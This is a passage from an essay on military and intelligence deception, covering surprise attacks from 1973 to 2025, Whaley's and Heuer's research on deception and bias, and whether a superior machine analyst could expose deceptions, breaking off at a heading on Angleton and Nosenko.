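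The United States made the same mistake despite having some excellent evidence. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a report in mid-September described the Syrian movements as war preparations disguised as training. Another, on 29 September, described a planned assault by at least four Syrian divisions along 80 kilometres of the Golan Heights, with every unit due in position by the end of the month. Other evidence suggested otherwise, such as a Syrian officer's claim that the build-up was defensive. On 4 October an NSA intern presented a more worrying reading of the signals to the CIA, which was sceptical, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. In their joint warning report that afternoon, the agencies said they did not expect war.

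Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 19, or 5 per cent, on a war that autumn. The Egyptian exercise does not change the odds, because Egypt would have held one anyway. If the detailed report of a Syrian plan is ten times as likely when war is coming as when it is not, the odds rise to 10 to 19. If Syrian units then take up the positions named in the report, and that is twice as likely when war is coming, the odds rise to 20 to 19, slightly better than even. These numbers are invented, but an even chance of invasion would surely have justified calling up reserves.

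Analysts could also have found an error in the Concept without secret information. The Concept described what Egypt would need to win a large war, but in October 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided on a small one. He planned to seize a strip 8 to 12 kilometres wide under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles and force the great powers to negotiate. American analysts came close to recognising this in May 1973, when they wrote that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences. Of all these cases, 1973 is probably the one in which better analysis of the same data would have helped most, although it could hardly have revealed the date of the attack.

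### India, 1998

In 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The photographs were "as clear as mud", according to documents that Burr (2013) published. But the United States pressed India not to test, and India held back (Richelson 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*).

The protest also showed India what the satellites could see. Clark (2021) describes how India used that knowledge when it prepared to test again in 1998. Crews worked at night and put their equipment back by dawn. They hung netting over the work and used code words and false identities. The Independent reported that India also seemed to have timed its preparations for gaps in satellite coverage. On 11 May, India exploded its devices and announced the tests itself. Pike (1998) noted in *A Major Intelligence Failure* that the White House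 had received no warning and still had no independent confirmation that afternoon.

Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official inquiry, told a press conference that American failure and Indian secrecy were about equally to blame (CIA, 1998). American agencies collected far more photographs than their staff could examine, and only one analyst regularly worked on the problem. After the tests, the inquiry gave ten analysts about five days with the material on the test areas, and they began to find signs that something had been going on.

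Those ten analysts knew the answer, which makes any search easier. The Pokhran site had also been active since the early 1990s, so activity there proved little. An analyst in May 1998 had to notice that the last few days were unusual. A machine that compared every photograph with a decade of ordinary days at the site would have had a much better chance of noticing than one overworked person, but India's night work had removed part of the evidence before any camera passed over.

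American officials also misjudged India's new government. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had promised in its election platform to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. Jeremiah said the Americans had assumed the party would behave like Western politicians and drop the promise in office. Indian officials told them that a new National Security Council would come first. Some of those officials may have believed this, since few senior figures knew about the tests. Pakistan had warned of a test, but when a journalist raised this, Jeremiah replied that it had been doing so "since about 1974". Pakistan was right, but like the Cuban exiles, it had given the same warning too often to be taken seriously.

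The popular story, from press reports, that India distracted the satellites in 1998 by preparing fake missile tests elsewhere is less well supported than the other stories about that year. Jeremiah gave it little credence, and when a journalist asked about deception, he spoke of effective denial.

### Kosovo, Russia and Iran

Serbian forces in Kosovo could make NATO waste bombs on decoys. NATO aircraft attacked Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, mostly from above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire. The Serbs kept many of their tanks in woods, barns and villages, and left dummies in the open. In September the NATO commander, General Wesley Clark, said the aircraft had hit 93 tanks. Newsweek reported the following May that US Air Force investigators had found only 14 destroyed tanks on the ground. NATO stood by its figure. The Serbs could have towed away damaged tanks, so 14 is a minimum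 for the number hit, and nobody knows how much of the gap the decoys explain.

The decoys could deceive pilots as long as nobody on the ground checked them. Better analysis would have caught some, because a wooden tank has no warm engine and leaves no tracks. Better analysis would have been less useful for finding a real tank hidden in a barn.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones that its security service had hidden in lorries inside Russia. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took more than eighteen months to prepare. The drones sat in wooden cabins whose roofs opened by remote control near the bases. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about ten of those were destroyed.

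Russia had many more satellites than Ukraine, and its police could have stopped any of the lorries. Neither advantage helped while the lorries looked like ordinary freight, which they did until their roofs opened. Better analysis alone probably could not have prevented the attack unless Russia had some record, such as a purchase or a border crossing, that distinguished these lorries from others.

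The American attack on Iran's nuclear sites three weeks later is weaker evidence on this question, because the United States had the better sensors. But the deception also relied on observers recognising an object and misjudging its purpose. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that some bombers had flown west over the Pacific as a decoy while seven B-2s flew east towards Iran with minimal communications. Amateur flight trackers and news organisations followed the western group, correctly identifying the aircraft as American bombers but drawing the wrong conclusion about where the attack would come from.

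### What stayed hidden

Large objects that had to stay in one place tended to be discovered. The launch sites in Cuba were discovered about five weeks after the first missiles arrived, and satellites detected India's 1995 preparations for a nuclear test. This is partly because the chance of detection accumulates with each pass of a camera. If each pass has a one in ten chance of revealing an object, the object has a 35 per cent chance of staying hidden through ten passes and only a 4 per cent chance through thirty. If a better camera raises the chance to three in ten per pass, the object has a 3 per cent chance of staying hidden through ten passes.

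Intentions and dates stayed hidden much more often. Only a few people knew of Sadat's decision until days before the attack, and cameras could not detect it. Better sensors showed Israel more of the Egyptian army, but the extra detail was as consistent with an exercise as with an attack. Numbers and small objects also tended to stay hidden, such as the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and the drones in their cabins.

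Long exposure can help the deceiver too. Foreign analysts learned what Pokhran and the Suez Canal positions were for by watching years of activity there, but that activity also made the final preparations look normal. The disguised Soviet command sites outside Moscow lasted for decades. Korea is an exception to any rule that larger forces are harder to hide, because China hid whole armies there for weeks by moving them on foot and in the dark.

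There is a reason to expect the division between objects and intentions, but these cases alone would support it only weakly. There are fewer than ten, and historians chose to study them because the surprises were famous. Build-ups that analysts read correctly usually get much less attention, and deceptions that nobody exposed get none. The cases are also not independent. Hansen notes that Moscow trained Egyptian forces in deception before they crossed the canal, and American agencies were among those deceived in Korea, Cuba, Egypt and India. Some of the apparent success of maskirovka may therefore reflect the habits of one group of analysts.

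## How often does deception work, and is the victim's bias to blame?

In the collection of battles that the historian Barton Whaley began in the 1960s, attackers who used deception surprised their enemies more than nine times out of ten, though his figures are less solid than they look. A victim with no biases would still have guessed wrong in many of these battles. Many later writers explain the attackers' success by the victim's psychology, because people tend to see what they expect to see, and a deceiver shows it to them. If bias were the whole explanation, an analyst without human biases would be very hard to fool.

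### Whaley's count

For *Stratagem* (1969), Whaley searched the standard histories of sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968. He defined deception by what the attacker intended and surprise by what the victim failed to predict, so neither implied the other. *Deception Maxims* (1980), a CIA-sponsored study, analysed a larger version of his collection of cases, with 232 engagements from 1914 to 1973.

| Circumstances | Engagements | Surprise followed | Share |
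|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker used deception | 138 | 129 | 93% |
| Attacker did not use deception | 86 | 27 | 31% |
| Deception matched the target's beliefs | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Deception did not match the target's beliefs | 21 | 17 | 81% |

A few engagements are missing from each comparison, presumably because the histories did not give enough detail.

The lower half of the table is the main statistical support for what the 1980 study calls Magruder's principle, that it is easier to maintain an opponent's existing belief than to give him a new one. In 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate general John Magruder delayed a much larger Union army at Yorktown, Virginia, partly by marching the same few troops back and forth in view of its scouts. The Union commander, George McClellan, habitually overestimated the forces against him, so Magruder only had to reinforce his fear that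 he faced a large army.

Whaley concluded from his cases that a deceiver nearly always succeeds, however practised the victim is at deception. The British were the most methodical deceivers of the Second World War, yet by Whaley's account a flimsy German pretence kept them expecting an invasion of Britain for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it. These cases don't show whether a much better analyst would also be deceived, because deceiving people is a different skill from noticing deception, and all of Whaley's victims were human staffs of broadly similar ability.

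### Problems with the sample

The 31 per cent rate of surprise without deception depends mostly on how many ordinary battles Whaley chose to include. In 1969 he had 114 operations that involved surprise, deception or both, and he added 53 ordinary battles that he knew had involved neither. Thirty of the 114 had achieved surprise without deception, so the rate among all 83 operations without deception was 36 per cent. With no ordinary battles, the rate would have been 100 per cent, and with 530 it would have been about 5 per cent. Whaley thought he had found nearly all the strategic surprises of the period, but he only sampled the ordinary battles, so the true rate is probably well below a third. That would make deception look even more useful than it does in the table.

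The 93 per cent, on the other hand, is probably too high. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley explained that only six of his cases had come to him already labelled as deceptions. He found others by looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. A deception that fooled nobody was less likely to prompt such a search. But this cannot account for the whole pattern. The 1980 figures include 59 engagements with neither surprise nor any known deception. Even if there was an unknown failed deception in every one of them, the success rate would still be about 65 per cent.

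Failed deceptions that never led to a battle are harder to allow for, because Whaley's collection consists almost entirely of battles. One such failure was Cockade, the British attempt to make the Germans expect a cross-Channel attack in 1943. No invasion followed, so historians of battles had nothing to record, and Cockade is not among Whaley's cases. The British and American governments had not yet opened their wartime deception files when he finished his research. He must have missed some successes because of the closed files too, but a success usually results in a puzzling defeat that historians try to explain, while a failure may be recorded only in the archives.

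The comparison between deceptions that matched the target's beliefs and those that did not is weaker still. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in fifty if matching the target's beliefs made no difference. But the gap depends on only eight failures, four in each group. If two of the four failures in the smaller group had really ended in surprise, the p-value would be about 0.25, which is weak evidence of a difference. It is also difficult to establish what a commander believed before a battle. Historians often infer his beliefs from what he did, so a commander who fell for a story looks, in retrospect, as if he had been ready to believe it.

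An attacker can also achieve surprise and still lose the war, as Japan did after Pearl Harbor. Daniel and colleagues would count a deception as a success only if the deceiver benefited from what the target did. Whaley compared casualties, which are closer to that test than surprise is. After he removed the most extreme tenth of cases, attackers with surprise inflicted more than five times as many casualties as they suffered, while attackers without it inflicted about as many as they suffered (1.1 to 1). With the extreme cases included, the ratio for surprise attacks was 14.5 to 1, largely because of a few mass surrenders.

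Surprise clearly helped attackers, but some of their advantage may have come from their general competence. A staff that can organise a convincing deception is probably also good at organising supplies, artillery and everything else that wins battles. Van Vleet (1985), in *Tactical Military Deception*, reanalysed Whaley's data for the US Army and treated deception as a multiplier of combat power. Measuring that multiplier would require pairs of similar attacks by similar armies, with and without deception, and there are very few such pairs in history.

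### How a victim without biases would do

Suppose an attacker can land on either of two beaches and makes both look equally likely. A defender who reasons perfectly will still choose the wrong beach half the time. With three equally likely beaches, the same defender will be wrong two times out of three. Whaley saw that the first false alternative raises the chance of error the most. Going from three alternatives to nine raises it only from 67 to 89 per cent, and he thought this would take at least three times as much planning, false traffic and dummy equipment.

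Van Vleet shows the same thing with a duel in which the deceived side makes no mistake in reasoning. Two forces, Blue and Red, must each see the other to shoot, and the first accurate shot wins. Blue sets up a dummy. If the dummy looks more real than Blue does, Red shoots at it and loses. If it looks exactly like Blue, Red has an even chance of choosing the right target, while Blue has only one target to consider. Red can move closer to tell them apart, but this gives Blue time to shoot first.

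If the typical victim in Whaley's collection faced two or three plausible attacks and had no good way to choose among them, between half and two-thirds of victims would have been surprised even if they had reasoned perfectly. This estimate is rough because real alternatives are rarely so evenly balanced, and a rich defender can guard more than one place. But it suggests that bias explains at most the gap between that range and the observed surprise rate of 93 per cent.

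Magruder's principle does not require bias either. Suppose a deceiver wants the target to be 95 per cent sure of a false story (odds of 19 to 1), and can plant independent-looking reports that are each three times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. A target who gives the story an 80 per cent chance starts at odds of 4 to 1 and needs two reports, which raise the odds to 36 to 1. A target who gives it a 20 per cent chance starts at 1 to 4 and needs four reports to reach about 20 to 1. Both apply Bayes' theorem correctly, but the first is easier to deceive because he starts closer to the false conclusion.

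A biased target would cling to its beliefs more firmly than the evidence justified. This would help a deceiver who wants to confirm a belief but hinder one who wants to change it. If such bias were the main reason deception succeeds, deceptions that went against the target's beliefs should have failed often, but 17 of the 21 succeeded. The deceivers in those cases presumably had unusually good control of the evidence, or they would not have tried. Still, the evidence available to the victims explains the result at least as well as flaws in their reasoning do.

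### False alarms and stolen plans

The clearest signs of bad reasoning in Whaley's data concern warnings. *Deception Maxims* reports that surprise was achieved in 92 per cent of engagements that followed false alarms and in 67 per cent of the others. This is known as the cry-wolf effect. In the 1969 version of the data, 17 of the 20 operations preceded by false alarms achieved surprise, compared with 85 of the other 143.

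Many of the apparent false alarms were correct when they were given. In at least five of the 17 surprises, the attacker postponed the operation after the earlier warnings: Germany's attacks on Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, France and the Soviet Union. Several superb sources, including Richard Sorge, the Soviet spy in Tokyo, lost credibility just before they gave the warning that mattered.

Whaley also found that, of 162 operations, 44 per cent started later than originally planned and 5 per cent started earlier, so an honest spy who correctly reported the planned date would be wrong about half the time. Suppose that a fabricator who invents dates is wrong 95 per cent of the time. When a source's date passes without an attack, the odds that the source is honest should fall by about half. Odds of 10 to 1 would become about 5 to 1, which still strongly favours honesty. The intelligence services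 that wrote off their sources after a missed date or two were discarding good information, and a superior analyst who knew how often armies postpone attacks would not have done so.

Some false alarms come from postponed attacks, but a deceiver can also cause them on purpose. Heuer notes that officers whose job is to watch for an attack tend to overestimate its probability, because they have rehearsed the signs of one so often. They are therefore hard to persuade that nothing is happening, and much easier to provoke into announcing several attacks that never come, so that their superiors stop listening. Some of this loss of trust is reasonable. If an enemy has massed troops on the border five times and gone home each time, the sixth build-up is weaker evidence of war than the first was, as Israel had reason to think in 1973.

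The ten intelligence windfalls from Whaley's research are more puzzling. The victims believed every planted war plan and rejected all but one of the genuine ones. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about one time in twenty. A commander who reversed his staff's verdict each time would have been right in nine of the ten cases.

Part of the explanation is that a forger can write a plan the enemy will find plausible and arrange a believable accident to lose it. A genuine plan is often meant to surprise the enemy, and nobody designs the way it goes missing. So plausibility is weak evidence of whether a plan is genuine, although it is usually the first thing people check. Selection may also have made the victims look worse than they were. If a defender believes a genuine plan and visibly prepares for the attack, the attacker may change the plan or call off the operation, and the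 case may never reach a collection like Whaley's.

The wish not to be fooled can also lead to serious mistakes. In November 1977 Sadat announced that he intended to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence, which had failed to foresee his attack four years earlier, judged that the offer was most likely a cover for another attack. Sadat came and spoke to the Israeli parliament, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

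### Heuer's explanation

Heuer, who taught courses for experienced intelligence analysts, drew on a new body of psychological experiments to explain why deception works so well. He observed that an analyst sees a problem early, when the evidence is vague, and then follows it as more scraps arrive. In experiments on vision, people who first saw a very blurred picture had more trouble recognising it even after it became clearer, because they had already formed a wrong idea of what it showed. An expert who has followed a crisis from the beginning can therefore be at a disadvantage compared with a minister who first looks at it a month later.

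Anchoring makes this worse. People who estimate a quantity tend to start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. In one experiment, researchers showed subjects that they were making this error, urged them to correct for it, and gave them new questions, but the subjects made the error again. Heuer reports the same result for many other biases, so telling analysts about a bias does little good.

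Since the evidence arrives in small pieces, no single piece seems important enough to overturn the existing view. The analyst explains away each slightly odd piece as it arrives. This is how American analysts missed the accumulated evidence before the 1973 war.

People also trust small samples too much. They are more confident in a conclusion from a few reports that all agree than in one from many reports that mostly agree. A deceiver can exploit this by making three reports agree perfectly, whereas thirty honest ones will always contain some contradictions. When a source is unreliable, people tend to decide whether they believe its report and, if they do, treat it as certain, even if it is only 80 per cent likely to be true. If a conclusion depends on five such reports, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three.

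Gaps in the evidence are even easier to overlook. In an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, subjects studied a diagram of ways a system could fail. Those given a version with obvious branches missing did not notice how much was absent, and their judgments suffered. A deceiver who forgets to simulate something is therefore in less danger than one who simulates it badly.

People can also keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Experimenters asked subjects to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and told them they were doing very well or very badly, regardless of their answers. Even after the experimenters explained this, the subjects still thought they were good or bad at the task, and so did people who had only watched. Heuer suggests that people find reasons for a belief and keep those reasons after the evidence is discredited. An intelligence service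 may therefore keep believing what a spy told it about the enemy after discovering that he is a double agent.

Heuer's best historical example comes from the British double-cross system. The British wanted to expose one of the agents they controlled so that the Germans would trust the others more. They had him behave more and more suspiciously, but the Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides, even when the clues were blatant. This looks like the effect of a fixed belief, but German case officers' careers also depended on their agents, so some of them might have understood the clues and kept quiet. Heuer distinguishes errors of thinking from errors of self-interest, and the German files would have looked much the same in either case.

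Most of his evidence comes from laboratories, where the experimenter knows the right answer, and he also concedes that it is hard to show that any particular historical mistake was caused mainly by a particular bias. He repeated several of the experiments with intelligence analysts in his classes and found the same effects, but these tests were informal.

### Which of these errors would a superior analyst avoid?

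A superior analyst would avoid most of the errors on Heuer's list, because they are failures of arithmetic or memory. A machine can easily multiply a long series of weak likelihood ratios, carry an 80 per cent reliability through a calculation without rounding it up to 100, remove everything that depended on a discredited spy, and keep a list of expected evidence that has not appeared. Heuer suggested that an analyst might escape anchoring by ignoring all earlier judgments and rethinking the problem from the beginning, though he admitted that no experiment showed that people could do this. Software can do it by giving the whole file to a new copy that has never seen the earlier conclusions.

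Other errors on the list come from thin evidence rather than faulty thinking. When the evidence is thin, even a perfect reasoner must rely mostly on what was likely beforehand. Suppose an enemy has attacked from the north in four out of five similar situations, and all the current reports are worthless. The right estimate is an 80 per cent chance of an attack from the north. If the enemy comes from the south this time, historians will see that the analyst held on to a preconception, and may well call it bias. But the estimate was correct given the information available, and a more intelligent analyst would have made the same one.

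This is also why Heuer doubted that telling analysts to be more suspicious would help. A suspicious analyst discounts all the evidence and so keeps the existing belief. If the deceiver's story matches that belief, suspicion can help the deceiver, because the reports that look most like plants are the true ones that do not fit. Heuer points out that magicians are happy to perform for an alert audience because they can use its alertness to direct its attention.

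The false map at Alam Halfa involves both kinds of problem. In August 1942, as Rommel prepared to attack the British line in Egypt, the British printed a map that marked an area of soft sand as firm ground. They left it for the Germans to find in a wrecked scout car near the German positions, and it disappeared. When Rommel attacked, his tanks got stuck in soft sand and used far more fuel than he had planned. Historians disagree about how much the map contributed, since minefields and air attacks had already delayed him and given him other reasons to turn where he did.

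Suppose nevertheless that the Germans relied on it. They had one document about ground that they could not easily survey, and nothing contradicted it, which is the kind of small, consistent sample that Heuer warns about. But trusting it was not foolish, because armies do lose maps in wrecked vehicles, and if nine out of ten captured maps are genuine, an analyst who trusts them will usually be right. A superior analyst would have kept in mind the 10 per cent chance that the map was false, and might have asked whether any driver remembered the area or whether a patrol could test the sand. Without the driver or the patrol, thinking harder about the map would not have shown what the ground was like.

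In 1976 Abraham Ben-Zvi compared five surprise attacks: Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, China's interventions in Korea and against India, and the war of 1973. In each case analysts had specific reports of preparations but set them aside because they conflicted with a long-standing assumption about what the enemy wanted. Ben-Zvi concluded that such reports deserve more weight. Heuer thought this was probably right, but objected that Ben-Zvi had looked only at cases that ended in an attack. Nobody had counted the times analysts dismissed equally alarming reports and were correct. Whaley's finding that every victim he studied had some warning has the same limitation. Without knowing how often similar warnings came to nothing, we cannot say how many of these victims should have known better.

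### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's remedy was to make analysts compare several explanations at once, so that they would not check the evidence against only one, as the krypton inspectors did. People are also poor at thinking of alternatives, and an analyst cannot choose the right explanation without having thought of it.

He later developed this advice into a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations, including deception, and makes a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst then goes row by row, judging how well each item fits every explanation, and discards any item that fits them all equally, however striking. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion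 depends on one or two items that might be false, and states what future events would change it.

The procedure tends not to eliminate deception as an explanation. A clever enough enemy could have planted almost anything, so no piece of evidence counts against deception. Heuer noticed in 1981 that once an analyst assumes deception, the idea is almost impossible to disprove. Likelihood ratios deal with this better, because a theory that fits many possible reports equally well gives each one a low probability. Suppose a source could have sent any of ten reports, and the vague theory "they are deceiving us" makes each equally likely, at 10 per cent. If an honest source would have had a 50 per cent chance of sending the report that arrived, the report favours honesty by 5 to 1, although it contradicts neither theory.

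Experiments with people have produced disappointing results. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave a complicated investigation to professionals, half of whom had experience in intelligence analysis. Both groups were biased towards the explanation they preferred, but the procedure significantly reduced the bias only among those without this experience. Participants mostly agreed about which explanation each item of evidence supported, but disagreed about how important the items were and gave more weight to those that supported their preferred explanation. A table that records only whether each item fits an explanation will not correct this.

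Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a more direct test in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*. They randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the procedure or not, on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. The analysts trained in the procedure did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. These results suggest that people find it hard to compare hypotheses by hand, which should be much less of a problem for a machine. They don't show that comparing hypotheses is a bad idea, since applying Bayes' theorem also involves comparing hypotheses.

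Machines can have similar weaknesses, though. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen language models the same tasks with the instructions either all in one message or spread over a conversation. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the instructions were spread out. The models tended to guess a full answer too early and keep relying on it after later messages had shown it to be wrong, much as Heuer's analysts did with their first reading of a crisis. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put the same pieces in a single message. Much stronger models have since replaced these, which date from early 2025 or before, so the 39 per cent figure is probably out of date. The tasks also contained no false information, so the models were failing at the easier problem of combining true information that arrived in pieces.

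## How can a better analyst expose a deception?

Analysts usually expose a deception by finding something the deceiver did not control or forgot to fake. They can compare channels, watch one place for years, study the fakes themselves, or collect evidence the deceiver did not expect them to have. Better reasoning helps with all of these methods, but some also require new information.

### Comparing channels

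*Deception Maxims* named one of its rules after R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. Jones's lemma holds that deception becomes harder as the target gets more channels of information. If a target has five channels, and the enemy has an independent one-half chance of controlling each, the chance that the enemy controls all five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent, so the target will almost always have at least one channel the enemy does not control.

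The calculation fails when the channels are connected. If one service runs all five agents and the enemy has a spy inside it, the chance that the enemy controls them all may be 50 per cent instead of 3. Even a one in five chance that the enemy controls either all the agents or none raises the figure to 12.5 per cent, four times that for independent agents. German controllers created such a connection in Britain when they told each new spy to contact one already in place.

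An analyst with an honest channel also has to work out which one it is. If four controlled agents name Calais and one honest agent names Normandy, the honest agent looks mistaken. Rather than go by how many sources agree, a superior analyst would ask how each source could know what it reported, which sources might share a handler, and how hard each report would be to fake.

Some pairs of channels are very hard to fake together. According to Jones's 1947 lecture *Scientific Intelligence*, a British aircraft photographed a German radar station on the Channel coast in February 1941, at almost the same time as one of his officers first picked up its transmissions. To fake both, Germany would have needed a decoy that looked and transmitted like a radar station.

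Jones thought an intelligence organisation should resemble a single human mind as closely as possible, and should therefore employ very few, very able people. Information arrives sorted by source, with photographs in one office and decoded messages in another, but it has to be reported by subject. The discoveries he valued most came when one person could connect a shadow on a photograph with a fragment of a decoded message. A superhuman analyst would probably gain most from existing data by making such connections, because it could hold all of the photographs, messages and agents' reports in mind at once. But it would need the originals rather than filtered summaries like those that reached MacArthur in Korea.

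### Looking for what does not fit

US Air Force analysts exposed the Soviet command sites near Chekhov and Sharapovo, which had passed for research facilities, by looking for anomalies and changes across ten years of imagery. According to Bruce, the discovery alarmed the Reagan White House because the sites implied that Soviet leaders were preparing to survive a long nuclear war.

Differences too small to notice in one photograph can add up over ten years. Suppose a site is either a laboratory or a command post, and each month's photograph is 1.05 times as probable if it is a command post. If the photographs are independent, 120 of them multiply the odds by 1.05¹²⁰, or about 350. An analyst who began at 100 to 1 against a command post would end at 3.5 to 1 in favour. A machine could repeat this calculation for every site in a country.

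The same multiplication magnifies mistakes. If the analyst is slightly wrong about what laboratories look like, and the true ratio is 1, the photographs are worthless, but the analyst's odds still rise 350-fold. Searching harder also produces more false alarms. An innocent site with 1,000 features, each with a 1 per cent chance of looking odd by accident, will have about ten oddities. The analyst therefore has to know how many oddities real laboratories have.

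Missing evidence can be as useful as an anomaly. Heuer advised analysts to ask what evidence an enemy plan would produce, how likely they would be to observe it, and what to conclude if they had not. Suppose an analyst has a 60 per cent chance of seeing farmers' complaints about damaged fields if an army is real, and a 10 per cent chance if it is fictitious. Seeing no complaints then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Five missing signs of this kind, if independent, cut the odds that the army is real by a factor of nearly 60.

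People tend to overlook such gaps, so human deceivers could usually leave things out. Against a superior analyst they would have to fake every sign it might look for, which could be far more work. But a missing sign is informative only if the analyst would have had a way to see it. Germany had no free agent in Kent in 1944 who could talk to the farmers, so it could not infer anything from hearing nothing from them.

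Analysts who find an anomaly may also meet resistance from colleagues. American agencies had already published reports of the fire at Rabta when an analyst found that Libya had staged it. Bruce remembers that publishing the correction was controversial, because uncovering a successful deception also uncovers the agency's earlier error. People with careers to protect would still decide whether to circulate a machine's findings.

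### Learning from the fakes

Germany prepared numbered decoy sites for the V-2, its long-range rocket. The British used these sites to estimate that Germany was planning on about 800 rockets a month. The real plan was for 900.

Numbering reveals information even when the numbered objects are decoys. Suppose sites are numbered from 1 to some unknown total, and analysts find five at random, the highest being number 40. The standard estimate of the total is 40 + 40/5 − 1 = 47. This works even if all five are decoys, as long as the real and false sites share one series. A deceiver who anticipated this could skip some numbers, but that would make its own paperwork more confusing.

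A deceiver's precautions can also show what it is worried about. Anyone who had seen the metal sheets around the crates on Soviet ships bound for Cuba could have inferred that the Soviets were hiding something from infrared cameras, but the sheets alone would not have identified the cargo. If a superior analyst correctly recognized a deception, it could combine many such clues with its knowledge of engineering and the deceiver's habits, and might recover much of the truth.

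### Evidence the deceiver did not expect

Observations are useful to an analyst when they would come out differently if the analyst were wrong. Simply collecting more information may not help. Heuer reports that in experiments, people who received more information generally became much more confident but no more accurate, because they fitted it into the view they already held.

In June 1940, Jones concluded that Germany was using radio beams to guide bombers to British cities at night. The Germans had disguised the receivers in their aircraft as equipment for landing in poor visibility. A leading expert on radio waves objected that such short waves could not bend far enough round the earth to reach a bomber over England, and officials nearly cancelled a flight to search for the beams. Churchill ordered it to go ahead. On the night of 21 June, the aircraft found the beams at the frequencies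 and location Jones had predicted. If he had been wrong, it would very probably have found nothing there.

Jones said that an expert like this is a source who spies on the laws of nature. No government can falsify those laws, but the expert can misread them. A superior analyst might have done the physics correctly and been almost sure of the beams without a flight, but it would still have had to persuade the air force. Jones warned that if an intelligence officer raises the alarm before knowing what the danger is, people may not act on it.

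A deceiver can prepare only for sensors it knows about. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had learned a lot about American satellites from spies and press leaks. According to Bruce, an American committee on deception set up in 1984 therefore promoted new collection programmes under special secrecy. An analyst can suggest new sensors, but somebody has to build them and keep them secret, and their advantage shrinks once the other side finds out about them.

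The target can also hide what it believes. The British improved Fortitude by reading German assessments, and Egypt learned Israel's assumptions from interviews. Without that feedback, a deceiver does not know which lies need more support. An AI system that answered anybody's questions would have a serious weakness, because a deceiver could ask what it had concluded.

Acting on a discovery tends to reveal it. The British jammed the German beams, and after the Germans realised this, they introduced a more accurate system. Jones repeats a story that for more than two months nobody dared to tell Göring, who had called the beams unjammable, that they were being jammed.

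### The price of suspicion

An analyst who looks for deception will also doubt honest sources. In November 1939 the British naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous report describing two kinds of German radar, large rockets, glider bombs and an experimental station at Peenemünde. The report was largely correct, but many people argued that it must be a German plant because no one person could know so much. Jones trusted it, and a detail about how the Germans measured a bomber's distance helped him work out another of their beam systems several months before they used it. The British jammed that system the first time the Germans relied on it to mark targets.

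A simple calculation shows what suspicion costs. An analyst starts with even odds between A and B. An honest source reports the truth 90 per cent of the time. A controlled source always says "A", whatever the truth. If *c* is the chance that the enemy controls the source, the probability of hearing "A" is *c* + 0.9(1 − *c*) when A is true and *c* + 0.1(1 − *c*) when B is true. After a report of "A", the analyst should believe it with this probability:

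(0.9 + 0.1*c*) / (1 + *c*)

The analyst's confidence is 90 per cent with no suspicion that the source is controlled, 77 per cent if the chance of control is 20 per cent, and 63 per cent if it is 50 per cent. If the source is honest, guarding against deception has made the analyst less confident in a source that could be trusted.

More reports can restore the analyst's confidence, but only if they come from separate sources. The table shows how strongly the analyst should believe A when every source says "A", assuming a 20 per cent chance of control.

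| Number of reports | Enemy may control each source separately | Enemy controls all of them or none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 92% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 77% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 71% |

Ten matching reports from a single network are weaker evidence than one report. Ten honest, independent sources, each wrong one time in ten, would all get the right answer only 35 per cent of the time, while sources controlled by the deceiver would agree every time. Human staffs have often found such perfect agreement reassuring, but a superior analyst would find it suspicious.

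In this example a controlled source would never report "B", so a source that does must be honest. The analyst should then believe B with 90 per cent confidence, however high the initial suspicion was. Suspicion should lower the analyst's confidence only in reports that the deceiver would want to send.

People are rarely so selective in their suspicion, which leads to Heuer's paradox: greater alertness to deception can make analysts rely more on their preconceptions and so make them easier to deceive. For example, an analyst who has heard several planted reports might give A an 80 per cent chance. If an honest source then reports "B", the analyst should lower that to 31 per cent, by the calculation above. An analyst who assumes that the conflicting report is the planted one will leave it at 80 per cent.

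Heuer also explains why people may see deception where there is none. They remember deceptions but forget the occasions when an enemy could have deceived and did not. They find a clever enemy plan a more satisfying explanation of a puzzling event than a blunder or a disobeyed order. But analysts may avoid suspecting deception because it would undermine all the evidence they have. Heuer sees no objective way to measure whether American analysts were too suspicious or not suspicious enough.

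*Deception Recognition* (McPherson, 2010) quotes another of Heuer's rules, that an analyst should keep the possibility of deception open until something disproves it or a systematic search has found no evidence of it. Almost nothing can disprove a deception, so the analyst mostly has to rely on the search and needs some idea of when to stop.

### Angleton and Nosenko

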